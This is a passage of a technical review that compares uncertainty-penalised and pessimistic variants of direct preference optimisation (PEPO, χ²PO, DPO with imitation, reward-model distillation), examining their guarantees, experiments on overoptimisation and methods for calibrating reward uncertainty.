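and the all-policy coefficient, $C^{\text{all}}$, is the largest value of this expression for any policy.

One of Barla and colleagues' small experiments has a single prompt with three responses, which make up 4%, 93% and 3% of the data. The second response is the best. A policy that always gives it has a coefficient of 1/0.93, or about 1.08, which is $C^*$. A policy that always gives the third response has a coefficient of 1/0.03, or about 33, which is $C^{\text{all}}$. If the required number of comparisons grows in proportion to the coefficient, a method that depends on $C^{\text{all}}$ needs about 31 times as many as one that depends on $C^*$, because it must rule out responses that a good policy would never give.

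DPO's known guarantees depend on $C^{\text{all}}$. In language, nearly every possible response is absent from the data, so $C^{\text{all}}$ is infinite if the class of policies is unrestricted. A guarantee that depends on $C^*$ instead expresses formally what it means to avoid overoptimisation, because errors about rare or absent responses no longer ruin the comparison with a well-covered policy.

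Barla and colleagues' theorem states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, PEPO falls short of any comparison policy on the KL-regularised objective by at most

$$\tilde O\left(\sqrt{\frac{C^*\,e^{R_{\max}}\,|X|\,|Y|^2\,\log(1/\delta)}{N}}\right)$$

where $N$ is now the size of the whole dataset, $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, and $|X|$ and $|Y|$ are the numbers of possible prompts and responses. The notation $\tilde O$ hides constants and slower-growing factors. For large β and good coverage, the theorem also gives a bound that shrinks with $1/N$ instead of $1/\sqrt N$.

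Unlike earlier results for pessimistic DPO methods, this one does not require the developer to know $\pi_{\text{data}}$. That matters in practice because popular datasets contain answers from proprietary models whose probabilities are not public.

The proof covers only finite tables of prompts and responses, in which each response to each prompt has its own free parameter, so the policy cannot generalise from one prompt to another. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ answers of 20 tokens. The bound contains the square of that number, so it gives no useful estimate of the error in a language model. The proof also assumes that repeated comparisons are split evenly between the subsets, but in the language experiments each prompt contributes only one pair, which is used to train only one policy.

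The ensemble size in the theorem is similarly remote from practice. It requires

$$L = \left\lceil \tfrac72\log\frac{|X|\,|Y|^2}{\delta}\right\rceil$$

For one prompt, three responses and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 19 policies. Barla and colleagues used two to four for their language models. They also found that three policies worked best in a simulation with 20 responses, for which the formula gives 32.

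### Results on language models

Barla and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B, Mistral-7B, an 8B Llama 3.1 model and Yi-34B on UltraFeedback. Llama-3-70B-Instruct judged each trained model's answers to AlpacaEval 2.0 against the answers that model gave before preference training. All runs used one random seed.

DPO's win rate rose during the first few passes through the data and then fell sharply. PEPO's win rate rose and then levelled off with two policies for the 7-billion-parameter models and three for Llama. Using more policies made Zephyr and Mistral worse, presumably because each policy had less data. Barla and colleagues also call the Yi-34B results convincing.

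The table compares the token version of PEPO with two other pessimistic methods, χ²PO (from *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*) and DPO with an added term for imitating the responses in the data. It gives win rates at each method's best checkpoint, with standard errors.

| Model | PEPO | χ²PO | DPO with imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 76.1 ± 1.5 | 70.7 ± 1.6 | 69.7 ± 1.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 87.2 ± 1.2 | 82.8 ± 1.3 | 72.4 ± 1.6 |

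PEPO's lead of 4 to 5 points over χ²PO is larger than the noise from the choice of prompts, although another seed could change the lead. The table uses each method's best checkpoint, so it measures peak quality, and the curves over training are better evidence about overoptimisation.

The three-response experiment shows how χ²PO can fail. χ²PO treats a response as well understood if the reference policy gives it a high probability. When Barla and colleagues set the reference probability of the best response to 0.00025, χ²PO treated that response as poorly understood even though it made up 93% of the data. PEPO identified the best response because the training data for each of its policies contained plenty of evidence in that response's favour.

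### Where the benefit arises

Barla and colleagues varied the constant in the loss and saw no substantial difference in performance, though they give no figures. However, the number of policies determined whether the win rate levelled off or fell. The researchers regard the minimum over policies as the main source of pessimism.

A rough calculation supports them. Without any shift, a policy with enough data is about as likely to overestimate a response as to underestimate it. The chance that all the policies overestimate it is then about 25% for two independent policies and 6% for four. The minimum is therefore already a cautious estimate most of the time, for both responses in a pair.

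The ablation shows only that PEPO's gains do not depend on a constant shift. Such a shift treats well-understood and doubtful pairs alike, so the result leaves open whether a shift that varied with uncertainty would help. The ablation therefore does not test the penalties in Houliston and colleagues' losses.

The minimum may not deserve all the credit either. Combining several models often improves results without any pessimism, and one of Barla and colleagues' own variants suggests that this happens here. To speed up rejection sampling, they replaced the minimum with

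$$\text{mean of } \pi_\ell - \eta\cdot\text{standard deviation of } \pi_\ell$$

The guarantee requires η to be $\sqrt{L-1}$, but 0.1 worked better. For response C in the earlier example, the minimum is 0.10, the plain average is 0.40 and this variant gives 0.37, so the variant is close to a plain average. It had the highest win rate in the paper's comparison of generation methods for Llama, ahead of the token version. That comparison covers only the first three passes through the data, so the stricter minimum could still matter more later, when a single DPO policy has deteriorated further. Testing a plain average over all of training would show whether it does.

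The amount of training is another confounder. With three subsets, each policy makes a third as many updates per pass as the single DPO policy, so it may need three times as many passes to move equally far from the reference policy. This could explain part of the levelling off. A simple control would be to train one policy on a third of the data for the same number of passes.

If the minimum explains the gains, it probably works because it affects responses that appear in no pair. A shift or weight changes what a policy learns from the two responses in a pair but does not control what happens to unseen responses. Policies trained on different subsets may drift towards different unseen responses, and the minimum suppresses any response that only one of them favours. It cannot suppress a drift they share. For example, if annotators tend to choose longer answers, all the subsets will contain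 that tendency, and the policies will agree on answers that are too long.

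## Whether penalising the pairs in the data limits overoptimisation

If overoptimisation comes mainly from responses that appear in no pair, penalising uncertain pairs may do little to prevent it.

### Old responses and new ones

Subtracting uncertainty from reward comes from reinforcement learning (RL), where the policy generates a response, a reward model scores it, and the update uses the score minus the uncertainty. If the policy drifts towards strange text, the penalty applies to that text too. In DPO, the developer computes the uncertainties for the responses in the dataset, and they stay the same even if the policy later generates different text.

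The objection also requires that DPO can move probability to responses outside the data, and the toy examples and theorems earlier in the report support this. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three responses, A, B and C. The reference policy gives A and B a probability of one half each and C zero, and the only comparison favours A over B. The DPO loss is lowest whenever B has zero probability, so a policy that gives A 0.1 and C 0.9 is optimal. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual RL algorithm for language models, cannot produce this policy, because any probability on C makes the KL penalty infinite.

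This contrast depends on the reference policy giving C a probability of exactly zero, which language models never do. Suppose that the reference policy gives C one chance in a million and β is 0.1. A reward model that rates C 1.5 above A then makes the same bad policy optimal for RL, and the single comparison of A with B cannot rule out such a reward model. RL's advantage is instead that it samples C once C becomes likely, so a penalty can then act on C.

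A hypothetical example shows the difference. β is 0.05, and the reference policy gives answers A, B and C probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. An ensemble scores them 1.39, 0 and 1.5, with uncertainties of 0.9, 0.3 and 2.5. C is a bad answer that the ensemble overrates, and annotators have never compared it with another answer.

| Policy | A | B | C | Additive DPO loss | RL objective, no penalty | RL objective, penalty |
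|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C stays rare | 0.880 | 0.100 | 0.020 | 0.40 | 1.24 | 0.36 |
| C takes over | 0.088 | 0.010 | 0.902 | 0.40 | 1.31 | −1.02 |

Without a penalty, the RL objective is slightly higher for the policy that has moved to C. Subtracting the uncertainties makes it much lower for that policy than for the other. The additive DPO loss depends only on how likely the policy makes A relative to B. Both policies make A 8.8 times as likely as B, so the loss is the same for both. The same is true of plain DPO, the absolute shift, a pair weight and a prompt scale.

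The multiplicative loss is an exception because it multiplies the two implicit rewards by different factors. At β = 0.6 and τ = 2, cutting the probabilities of A and B to a tenth changes the penalised margin by 0.56, even though their ratio stays the same. If the annotator chose the more uncertain response, the margin falls, so the loss discourages shifting probability to the unseen response C. If the annotator rejected the more uncertain response, the margin rises and the loss encourages the shift.

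The remaining premise is that reward models are least uncertain about the responses in the data, since ensemble members that trained on the same pairs tend to agree on them. In Houliston and colleagues' example about herbs as a cure for cancer, the two answers from the dataset have uncertainties of about 0.25. Of the eleven answers their models generated for the same prompt, ten have higher uncertainties, and the average is 0.32. The ensemble had not trained on this pair, because the prompt comes from the test set. The difference could be larger for training pairs.

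However, the example also weakens the case for RL. The highest score among these answers, 3.125, went to a garbled list of cancer treatments that includes Aperol, barbiturates and "Lampshade". The dataset's chosen answer, which warns against treating cancer with herbs, scored 0.648. The garbled list's uncertainty is only 0.272, so subtracting it hardly affects the ranking. The penalty would have to be more than 100 times as strong to put the chosen answer ahead. Computing the penalty on new responses helps only if the ensemble members give them different scores, and here they mostly gave the garbled list similar, wrongly high scores.

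Xu and colleagues tested a simplified case with eight prompts, eight responses and small neural networks. DPO raised the probability of one response outside the preference data from 0.11 to 0.23. PPO's separate reward model also overrated some such responses, but PPO applied its KL penalty to the responses it sampled, which kept their probabilities low. Neither method used an uncertainty penalty, so in this case the KL penalty on sampled responses was enough to limit overoptimisation.

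### Do weaker updates leave less probability to displace?

A defender of pair penalties can reply that they reduce how much probability DPO shifts to unseen responses. DPO lowers the probability of rejected responses, and some of that probability moves to text outside the data. A penalty weakens the update on an uncertain pair, so less probability moves.

Suppose the reference policy gives A 0.05, B 0.85 and C 0.10, and the annotator prefers A to B. If each response has its own score in the policy, a DPO step raises A's score and lowers B's by the same amount, leaving C's score unchanged. C's probability still rises, because B loses more probability than A gains. Changing the two scores by 1 each raises C's probability to 0.18, whereas changing them by 0.5 raises it only to 0.14. With further training, A gains more probability than B loses, and C's probability eventually falls below 0.10.

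When responses share parameters, the drift can persist. Fisch and colleagues analyse a policy that ignores word order and gives each word a fixed probability. For a chosen and a rejected response of equal length, they prove that gradient descent keeps lowering an upper bound on the chosen response's probability. Probability shifts to text that repeats whichever word is most overrepresented in the chosen response. If a good answer about Portuguese tax law uses "allowance" three times more often than the rejected answer, and no other word differs as much, training favours a response that just repeats "allowance". Real language models are far more complex, but the example explains how training on two sensible responses can teach a policy to write nonsense.

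A shift or pair weight changes the size of a pair's gradient step but not its direction, so the policy follows the same path more slowly. A run that stops after a fixed number of steps therefore displaces less probability with the penalty, but it would also do so with a lower learning rate. Penalising uncertain pairs is better than lowering the learning rate only if those pairs displace more probability, relative to what the policy usefully learns from them, than other pairs do.

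The reply also doesn't apply to the additive shift or the multiplicative penalty, which both strengthen some updates on uncertain pairs. The argument best fits pair weights below 1 and the absolute shift.

### The GPT-2 experiment

Houliston and colleagues tested their penalties on GPT-2 Medium, a 2019 model with 355 million parameters. They trained it to imitate the chosen responses in Anthropic-HH, then ran one pass of DPO with low-rank adapters, β = 0.6 and batches of 32 pairs. They estimated the uncertainties with their ensemble of five reward models. They tried each penalty at three strengths, and used the settings that had worked best for plain DPO in all the runs.

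They scored the models' responses to 500 test prompts and separately examined the 50 test prompts whose chosen and rejected responses had the highest combined uncertainty. The table gives the mean scores. The reported standard errors range from 0.009 to 0.018.

| Source of the responses | 500 prompts | 50 most uncertain prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen responses in the dataset | 0.306 | −0.350 |
| Rejected responses in the dataset | −0.151 | −0.424 |
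| GPT-2 Medium before any fine-tuning | −0.298 | −0.524 |
| After imitation training | −0.026 | −0.253 |
| Plain DPO | −0.001 | −0.271 |
| Additive, 10% | −0.005 | −0.300 |
| Additive, 30% | 0.021 | −0.292 |
| Additive, 50% | −0.015 | −0.086 |
| Multiplicative, 10% | 0.056 | −0.069 |
| Multiplicative, 30% | 0.099 | −0.083 |
| Multiplicative, 50% | 0.097 | −0.222 |
| Absolute, 10% | 0.032 | −0.559 |
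| Absolute, 30% | 0.042 | −0.349 |
| Absolute, 50% | 0.028 | −0.289 |

On the 500 prompts, the additive penalty at 30% leads plain DPO by 0.022, about 1.4 standard errors of the difference, so the lead could easily be chance. The multiplicative penalty at 30% leads by 0.100, which is more than six standard errors and about a fifth of the gap between the dataset's chosen and rejected responses. The choice of prompts cannot explain the larger lead, but the standard errors do not include variation between training runs.

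#### The ensemble judged its own penalties

The ensemble that supplied the penalties also scored the outputs. Houliston and colleagues cite its 67% test accuracy as a reason to trust the evaluation, and they label the scores in their example responses as ensemble scores. They describe no other judge, so the experiment measures only a proxy.

The herb example suggests that the proxy is poor at judging text the models wrote. Ten of the eleven generated answers, including several that are plainly incoherent, scored above the dataset's sensible chosen answer. The exception was plain DPO's short, vague and harmless answer, which scored −0.270. On the 50 uncertain prompts, the ensemble also gave the responses of both the imitation model and the DPO model higher average scores than the ones annotators had chosen. Its scores are least trustworthy on these prompts, which Houliston and colleagues selected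 because the ensemble's members disagreed about them.

#### Little sign of overoptimisation to prevent

Plain DPO raised the score on the 500 prompts by only 0.025 over imitation training, a difference that could also be due to chance. Houliston and colleagues say that even this baseline took an extensive search for good settings. A model that has barely improved is unlikely to have passed its peak score, and they do not report scores during training that could show a decline. The multiplicative penalty's lead may therefore reflect better learning on this proxy rather than less overoptimisation.

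A change in β could explain the lead more simply. At 30% strength, the multiplicative loss multiplies the implicit reward of a response of average uncertainty by 1.3. If both responses in a pair have this factor, the loss is exactly plain DPO with β = 0.78 instead of 0.6. The search for DPO's settings included β values of 0.6 and 1 but none between them. Running plain DPO at β = 0.78 would show how much of the lead depends on using uncertainty.

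#### Did the additive shift vanish?

It is unclear from Houliston and colleagues' paper whether training used the ensemble's normalised scores. If it did, the additive shift was zero. The results table uses scores without this normalisation, but the training penalties may still have used normalised scores.

On the 50 uncertain prompts, the additive penalty at 50% leads plain DPO by 0.185. If the shift was zero, that lead is noise between runs, and the multiplicative penalty's lead of 0.188 on the same prompts is about the same size as the noise. Otherwise, the additive penalty had an effect, but only at one strength and on the prompts where the scores are least reliable.

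The strengths of the penalties are also uncertain. Houliston and colleagues describe a 30% penalty as roughly 30% of the mean implicit reward, but their printed formula for the additive shift uses one minus this figure, which would make "10%" the strongest setting. This would explain why the absolute penalty is furthest from plain DPO on the uncertain prompts at 10%, but not why the additive penalty is furthest at 50%. The formula also divides by the shift, so with normalised scores it could have divided by zero or magnified rounding errors.

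#### Sampling temperature

Houliston and colleagues also varied the sampling temperature, which controls how often a model picks less likely words, and scored 200 responses at each temperature. Plain DPO's scores fell the most as the temperature moved away from its best value, and the multiplicative and absolute penalties scored higher than DPO at every temperature. They present this as evidence of robustness to overoptimisation. High temperatures make a policy's rare responses more common, so the test is loosely relevant to the objection about unseen text. But the scores came from the same ensemble, and changing the temperature of a finished policy doesn't show what would happen if it were trained further.

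### A direct test

The experiment needs a setting in which plain DPO clearly gets worse with more training, and a judge that isn't used in the penalties. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* reports suitable DPO runs on summaries of Reddit posts, using a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, GPT-4o as the judge and three random seeds for each setting. At β = 0.05, the win rate was 55.8% after one pass through the data, 50.3% in the two-pass run and 38.0% in the four-pass run. A researcher could add the penalised losses to this set-up and see whether they prevent the fall of nearly 18 points.

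The judge should compare checkpoints from the whole run, not just the final ones, and the researcher should plot the win rate against both the number of training steps and the KL divergence from the reference policy. Suppose plain DPO's win rate peaks at a divergence of 10 and has fallen fifteen points by 30. If a penalised policy peaks later in training but follows the same curve against divergence, the penalty has only slowed its movement away from the reference. If the penalised policy has a higher win rate at a divergence of 30, the penalty has changed *which* responses gain probability, and a lower learning rate could not do the same.

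Several controls would separate uncertainty from side effects:

- Plain DPO with other learning rates and values of β, since most penalties change the effective size of one or the other.
- The same shifts or weights assigned to randomly chosen pairs. This keeps their distribution but removes any connection with doubt.
- RL with the same ensemble, which applies the penalty to fresh responses. If RL fails as well, the uncertainty estimates may be at fault and not the decision to penalise pairs.

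The same runs could test the objection about unseen responses. At regular intervals, the researcher would sample new responses from the policy and measure their uncertainty with an ensemble that was not used to compute the penalties. If the objection is right, this uncertainty should rise during training even with a pair penalty, and the win rate should fall as uncertainty rises. If the reply is right, both changes should be smaller than in plain DPO at the same divergence.

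### Pessimism without estimates for each pair

Other methods discourage the policy from favouring responses absent from the preference data, without estimating the uncertainty of any pair. One strengthens the penalty for moving away from the reference policy, another adds an imitation loss, and a third uses a set of plausible reward models.

#### A χ² penalty on distance

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* derives χ²PO from an objective that adds a χ² penalty to the usual KL penalty. Apart from constants, the χ² divergence is the average of $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ over the policy's responses. In the earlier table, moving to C multiplies the KL divergence by about 9, from 0.36 to 3.25. It multiplies the average ratio by about 25, from 1.6 to 40.7, because C is rare under the reference policy.

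Repeating the DPO derivation with both penalties changes one function in the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\chi^2} = -\log\sigma\Big(\text{clip}\big[\beta\,\phi(z_w) - \beta\,\phi(z_l)\big]\Big), \qquad \phi(z) = z + \log z, \qquad z = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

DPO uses $\log z$ instead of $\phi(z)$. The clipping keeps the margin between minus and plus twice the largest possible reward. The logarithm is still needed because the optimal policy under a χ² penalty alone can give some responses zero probability, which makes the derivation fail.

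The extra $z$ makes the loss sensitive to responses that don't appear in it. DPO's margin is 0.109 for both policies in the table. The χ²PO margin is 0.188 if C stays rare and 0.117 if C takes over, so the loss is lower for the policy that keeps its probability on A. A loss can therefore sometimes penalise unseen responses without computing anything on them, because probabilities sum to one and any probability C gains must come from A and B.

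An example in the paper has four responses, two of them so rare that about one in eight datasets of ten pairs contains neither. The true reward favours one of the rare responses, but a reward that favours the other fits such a dataset equally well. If the learner settles on the wrong reward, the policies at β = 0.1 are as follows.

| | Common, reward 0.5 | Rare, reward 1 | Rare, reward 0 | Common, reward 0 | True average reward |
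|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| DPO | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| χ²PO | 0.72 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.02 | 0.36 |

The DPO and χ²PO policies are based on the same wrong reward. DPO multiplies a response's probability by an exponential function of reward over β, whereas χ²PO's multiplier grows only about linearly once it is above 1. A rare response with a mistakenly high reward therefore gains some probability under χ²PO but cannot end up with nearly all of it. DPO also lowers the probability of every response that appears in the data, including the common response, which is decent.

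The guarantee for χ²PO depends on how well the data cover the policy it competes with, like PEPO's, but it applies to general policy classes instead of only to finite tables. The proof assumes that:

- annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model,
- the policy class contains the optimal policy for the combined penalty,
- the gaps between implicit rewards have a known limit, and
- both responses in each pair come from the reference policy.

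The last condition is the least likely to hold in practice, and its failure explains χ²PO's poor result in Barla and colleagues' three-response experiment. The bound also grows with $e^{2R_{\max}}$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward. The best β depends on quantities the developer does not know.

The experiments on Reddit summaries gave these win rates, with standard errors over three seeds:

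| β | Passes through the data | χ²PO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3 | 55.8 ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6 | 50.3 ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6 | 38.0 ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6 | 14.7 ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3 | 3.4 ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 0.5 ± 0.2 |

χ²PO does not seem to improve on DPO when both use their best settings. It greatly reduces the damage from training too long or choosing β too small, although its win rate still falls by more than eight points between one and four passes at β = 0.05. In win rates measured every 250 steps, DPO peaked after about half a pass and then declined, while χ²PO kept improving before levelling off. χ²PO also had a much lower KL divergence at the same β, so part of its advantage may come from stronger regularisation in general rather than a better choice of responses. Plotting win rate against divergence would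 help to separate these two effects.

#### An added imitation loss

DPO with supervised fine-tuning (DPO+SFT) adds a reward for giving high probability to responses from the reference policy:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\log\sigma(\rho) - \alpha\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

Apart from a constant, the average of $-\log\pi_\theta$ is the KL divergence with the two policies in reverse order, which becomes large if the trained policy rarely gives responses that the reference policy often gives. In the A, B and C example, it rises from 0.49 to 2.67 when the trained policy gives mostly C. The pairwise loss is the same for both policies, so even a small α favours the one that keeps C rare.

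The published guarantees for this objective assume that the policy class is convex, meaning that for any two models in the class, it also contains a model whose output probabilities are the average of theirs. This assumption fails in practice for large language models, because a single model generally cannot reproduce the average of two others with the same architecture. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* proves that the guarantee can fail when the policy class is not convex.

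In the four-response example, the learner can choose only between two policies, each of which favours one of the rare responses. The reference policy gives both of those responses the same probability, so the two policies have equal imitation loss and the imitation term does not help the learner choose between them. In a convex class, the learner could choose a mixture of the two with a lower imitation loss. An actual language model offers far more than two choices, so the example shows a worst case rather than what to expect in practice. In Barla and colleagues' comparison, DPO with an imitation term reached a lower peak than χ²PO on both models.

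Fisch and colleagues derive nearly the same loss, which they call p-DPO, as a form of pessimism. Among the reward functions that fit the labels almost as well as the best one, the KL term favours those that keep the policy near the reference. In a simplified case with one pair, the margin then has a finite target of $\log(a-1)$, where $a$ is β divided by the strength of the KL term. For $a$ = 10 the target is 2.20, the same as under label smoothing with ε = 0.1. In their experiments, however, p-DPO did no better than the methods that learn from an explicit reward model.

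#### Distillation from a set of reward models

Fisch and colleagues' main proposal trains a reward model first and then fits the policy's implicit margin to the model's predicted gap in reward:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}} = \Big(r(y_1) - r(y_2) - \big[\hat r(y_1) - \hat r(y_2)\big]\Big)^2$$

The target is finite because the reward model's scores are. To allow for errors in the reward model, the pessimistic version uses a set of them. Its objective looks for the policy with the largest worst-case improvement over the reference, and its loss takes the smallest distillation loss over the set and adds the same KL term as p-DPO:

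$$\min_i \mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}}(r_i) + \gamma\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big)$$

Fisch and colleagues' pessimistic method takes a minimum over losses, which lets the policy follow whichever reward model it already matches best. This seems at odds with pessimism, but they justify it with a theorem that the best worst-case policy is optimal for one of the reward models in the set. This isn't always true for a finite set. Suppose one model scores A at 1 and B at −1, another does the reverse, and the reference policy gives both an equal chance. Moving towards either A or B lowers the expected reward under one of the models, so the best worst-case policy is the reference itself, yet it isn't optimal for either reward model. The theorem requires the set to also contain averages of its members. With five separate models, minimising the loss can therefore produce a policy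 that favours one side of a disagreement where the pessimistic objective would produce a compromise.

Their main experiment tested robustness to a misleading pattern in the labels. They used an "oracle" reward model to relabel pairs of Reddit summaries, then selected 30,000 pairs so that the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time. The policies started from PaLM-2-XS and trained for 10,000 steps of 16 pairs, about five passes through the data. The five reward models in the ensemble trained on subsets with different length preferences. The oracle then scored the policies' summaries.

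When the longer summary was preferred in at most half of the pairs in the data, distillation from one reward model or from the ensemble beat both DPO and IPO, and the ensemble was generally best. When the longer summary was preferred in more than 60% of pairs, a single reward model did best. When the data favoured short summaries, the policy often matched an ensemble member whose training subset favoured long ones, which explains how the ensemble helped. But Fisch and colleagues knew about the length bias and built the ensemble around it, whereas random subsets would all have inherited the same bias.

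Without an artificial bias, the gains were small. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, with Gemini 1.0 Ultra as the judge, the ensemble version won 49.7% of comparisons against DPO and lost 46.9%. Distillation from a single reward model won 48.2% and lost the same share.

The oracle is a better measure of quality than Houliston and colleagues' ensemble, because it supplied the true labels rather than the penalties. But Fisch and colleagues used validation data to pick a checkpoint from each run, so their results compare policies near their peak performance and do not show whether distillation prevents a later decline.

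Distillation could answer the objection about unseen responses more directly, because it needs no preference labels once the reward models exist. A developer could therefore sample new responses from the policy during training, score them and add them to the loss. If the policy began to favour C, C would soon appear in the training pairs. Fisch and colleagues reused the original pairs in these experiments, so C would have remained absent from them.

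## Calibrating the uncertainty, and what it costs

A penalty is only as good as the uncertainty estimate behind it. An uncertainty of 0.9 should mean that the estimated reward is typically off by about 0.9. Nobody observes the true reward, so a developer has to check this indirectly, through people's choices.

### Probabilities and errors

A model's preference probabilities are calibrated if they match how often annotators choose the predicted winner, for example 80% of the time among pairs to which the model gives 80%. The usual measure, computed from the annotators' labels, is the expected calibration error (ECE). Abas and colleagues compute it by sorting predictions into ten bands of confidence and averaging the gaps between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of predictions in each band. A band with an average confidence of 85% and an accuracy of 70% has a gap of 0.15.

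A model can have a low ECE without being able to tell which response is preferred. If each pair lists its two responses in random order, a model that always gives the first one a 50% chance of being preferred has an ECE of zero. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, penalises this model with a score of 0.25, compared with 0 for a perfect forecaster.

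The penalties in DPO need an uncertainty that tracks errors in the reward. A reward model predicts 0.5 for both the evenly split summaries and the unfamiliar tax answers. Over many pairs of either kind, annotators choose the first response half the time, so the prediction is calibrated for both. But the predicted reward gap of zero is correct for the summaries and off by log(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9, for the tax answers. The probabilities can therefore be perfectly calibrated without showing a developer which pair deserves a penalty.

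By the same reasoning, a high error rate doesn't prove that uncertainties are too small. Houliston and colleagues' ensemble ranks about a third of test pairs wrongly. If annotators typically split 67 to 33 on these pairs, even a perfect reward model would get about a third wrong.

Abas and colleagues call their uncertainty signal calibrated in the abstract, but later say it is meant to weaken unstable updates, not to estimate calibrated probabilities. The ECE they report is computed from the verifier's probabilities and the judge's confidence, so it doesn't test whether pairs with a high *u* have larger errors. Their breakdown by confidence band is also hard to reconcile with the overall figure for DPO, which is 10.1 even though no band has a gap above 9.2 points.

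### Checks that need only labels

The easiest check is to compare held-out accuracy across bands of uncertainty. Suppose a reward model predicts a reward gap of 1.39 for every pair in two groups, with an uncertainty near zero in the first group and 2 in the second. If the uncertainties are right and the errors are Gaussian, annotators should choose the predicted winner 80% of the time in the first group and about 70% in the second. The predicted gap must be the same in both groups because smaller gaps lower accuracy regardless of uncertainty.

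An accuracy of 70% could also mean that the true split is 70 to 30 on every pair in the second group, and that the model overestimates the gap by the same amount each time. A second label per pair helps to distinguish this case from one where the true gaps vary. Two annotators agree 58% of the time if every pair splits 70 to 30, but about 74% of the time if the true gaps vary with a standard deviation of 2, because many pairs are then nearly unanimous in one direction or the other. A few hundred pairs with two labels each would be enough to see this difference.

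With many labels per pair, a developer can also check coverage, which is how often the true gap falls within the stated range. Suppose the model predicts a gap of 1.39 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and 62 of 100 annotators choose the predicted winner. The observed log-odds are 0.49, with a sampling error of about 0.21. The combined standard deviation is 0.54, so the prediction misses by 1.7 standard deviations. If the uncertainties are calibrated and roughly Gaussian, about 95% of predictions should miss by less than two. Five annotators per pair are too few for this test, because a 4–1 split has a sampling error of 1.1 and a 5–0 split has infinite log-odds.

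Uncertainty estimates must be checked against labels that were not used to produce them. When Khorasani and colleagues tested preference strength, they found a small difference in reliability between weak and strong preferences, but only when they hid one annotator's vote and predicted it from the others. When they reused the votes that had produced the label, agreement was 100% at every strength. They note that the test shows that strength is informative, not that it is calibrated as a probability.

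A judge that produces training labels needs the same check. In Abas and colleagues' data, human agreement is 72% where the judge's confidence is 61%, and 90% where its confidence is 88%. If agreement here means that a human label matched the judge's, the judge's confidence orders the pairs well by reliability but is too low on hard ones. Temperature scaling can correct such an error by dividing all the logits by one number fitted to held-out labels. Abas and colleagues use it for both the judge and the verifier.

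These checks reveal little about unfamiliar responses if the held-out pairs come from the same source as the training pairs. A developer should also sample responses from late checkpoints, when the policy has moved furthest from the reference, and ask people to compare them. Another option is to damage a good answer by shuffling its sentences or inserting irrelevant items. The correct preference is then known without annotators, and the developer can count how often the reward model scores the damaged version higher by more than two of its predicted standard deviations.

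### The right order on the wrong scale

An estimator can rank pairs correctly by uncertainty even when all its values are four times too large. In the example below, 80 of 100 annotators prefer the first response in each of three pairs. The second pair is A and B from the earlier sections. A simple rule assigns the pairs weights of 1, 0.75 and 0.5, from least to most uncertain.

| Correct uncertainties (first, second response) | Final margin, correct shift | Final margin, shift four times too large | Weight by rank, either scale |
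|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.1 | 1.19 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| 0.9, 0.3 | 0.79 | −1.01 | 0.75 |
| 1.2, 0.2 | 0.39 | −2.61 | 0.50 |

The weights depend only on the order of the uncertainties, so the error in scale doesn't affect them. The additive shift depends on their size, and the error makes the policy move against a clear majority on two of the three pairs. The error also affects TUR-DPO's weight, $1/(1+\bar u)$, but less seriously. It raises the ratio of the first pair's weight to the third's from 1.4 to 2.1.

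Weighting pairs by the rank of their uncertainty gives uncertainties of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 the same weights as 1, 2 and 3, so it penalises the least reliable pair in a dataset even if all the pairs are reliable.

If the estimator overstates its uncertainty fourfold everywhere, dividing the shift by four corrects the error completely. But if the error differs between subjects, for example fourfold on casual conversation and none on tax law, a developer would have to calibrate each subject separately, with enough held-out labels for each. A prompt with only one pair can't be calibrated separately, because the identification theorem implies that one pair is not enough to determine the prompt's scale.

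### A penalty that grows with the policy

In theory, reward model scores and implicit rewards share a unit, because both use the Bradley-Terry model, in which a gap of 1.39 means an 80–20 preference split. In practice, the implicit reward starts at zero for every response and grows during training, while the reward model's scores stay fixed. A shift of 0.6 therefore far outweighs margins of around 0.1 but has little effect once they reach around 5.

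Houliston and colleagues handle this by tying the penalty to the size of the implicit reward. They keep a moving average, updated at every batch $t$:

$$\bar r^{(t)} = \lambda\,\bar r^{(t-1)} + (1-\lambda)\,\hat r^{(t)}$$

Here $\hat r^{(t)}$ is the batch's mean implicit reward, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the running average changes. With λ = 0.9, an average of 0.5 and a batch mean of 1.0 give a new average of 0.55. The method then multiplies the uncertainties by a factor α, chosen so that a typical shift equals $z$ times the average, with $z$ set to 10%, 30% or 50%. This follows the paper's description, not its printed formula. With an average of 0.55, a typical raw shift of 0.6 and $z$ = 30%, α is 0.275 and the shift becomes 0.165. When the average reaches 2, α is 1 and the shift stays at 0.6.

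The penalty on this pair has more than tripled, although neither the reward model nor the evidence about the pair has changed. The penalty was close to zero at the start of training, when a pair with a wrong label already receives half of the maximum update. Houliston and colleagues say that $z$ = 30% roughly corresponds to a penalty of one standard deviation, but the penalty is a fixed share of an average that grows during training, so it can match one standard deviation at only one point.

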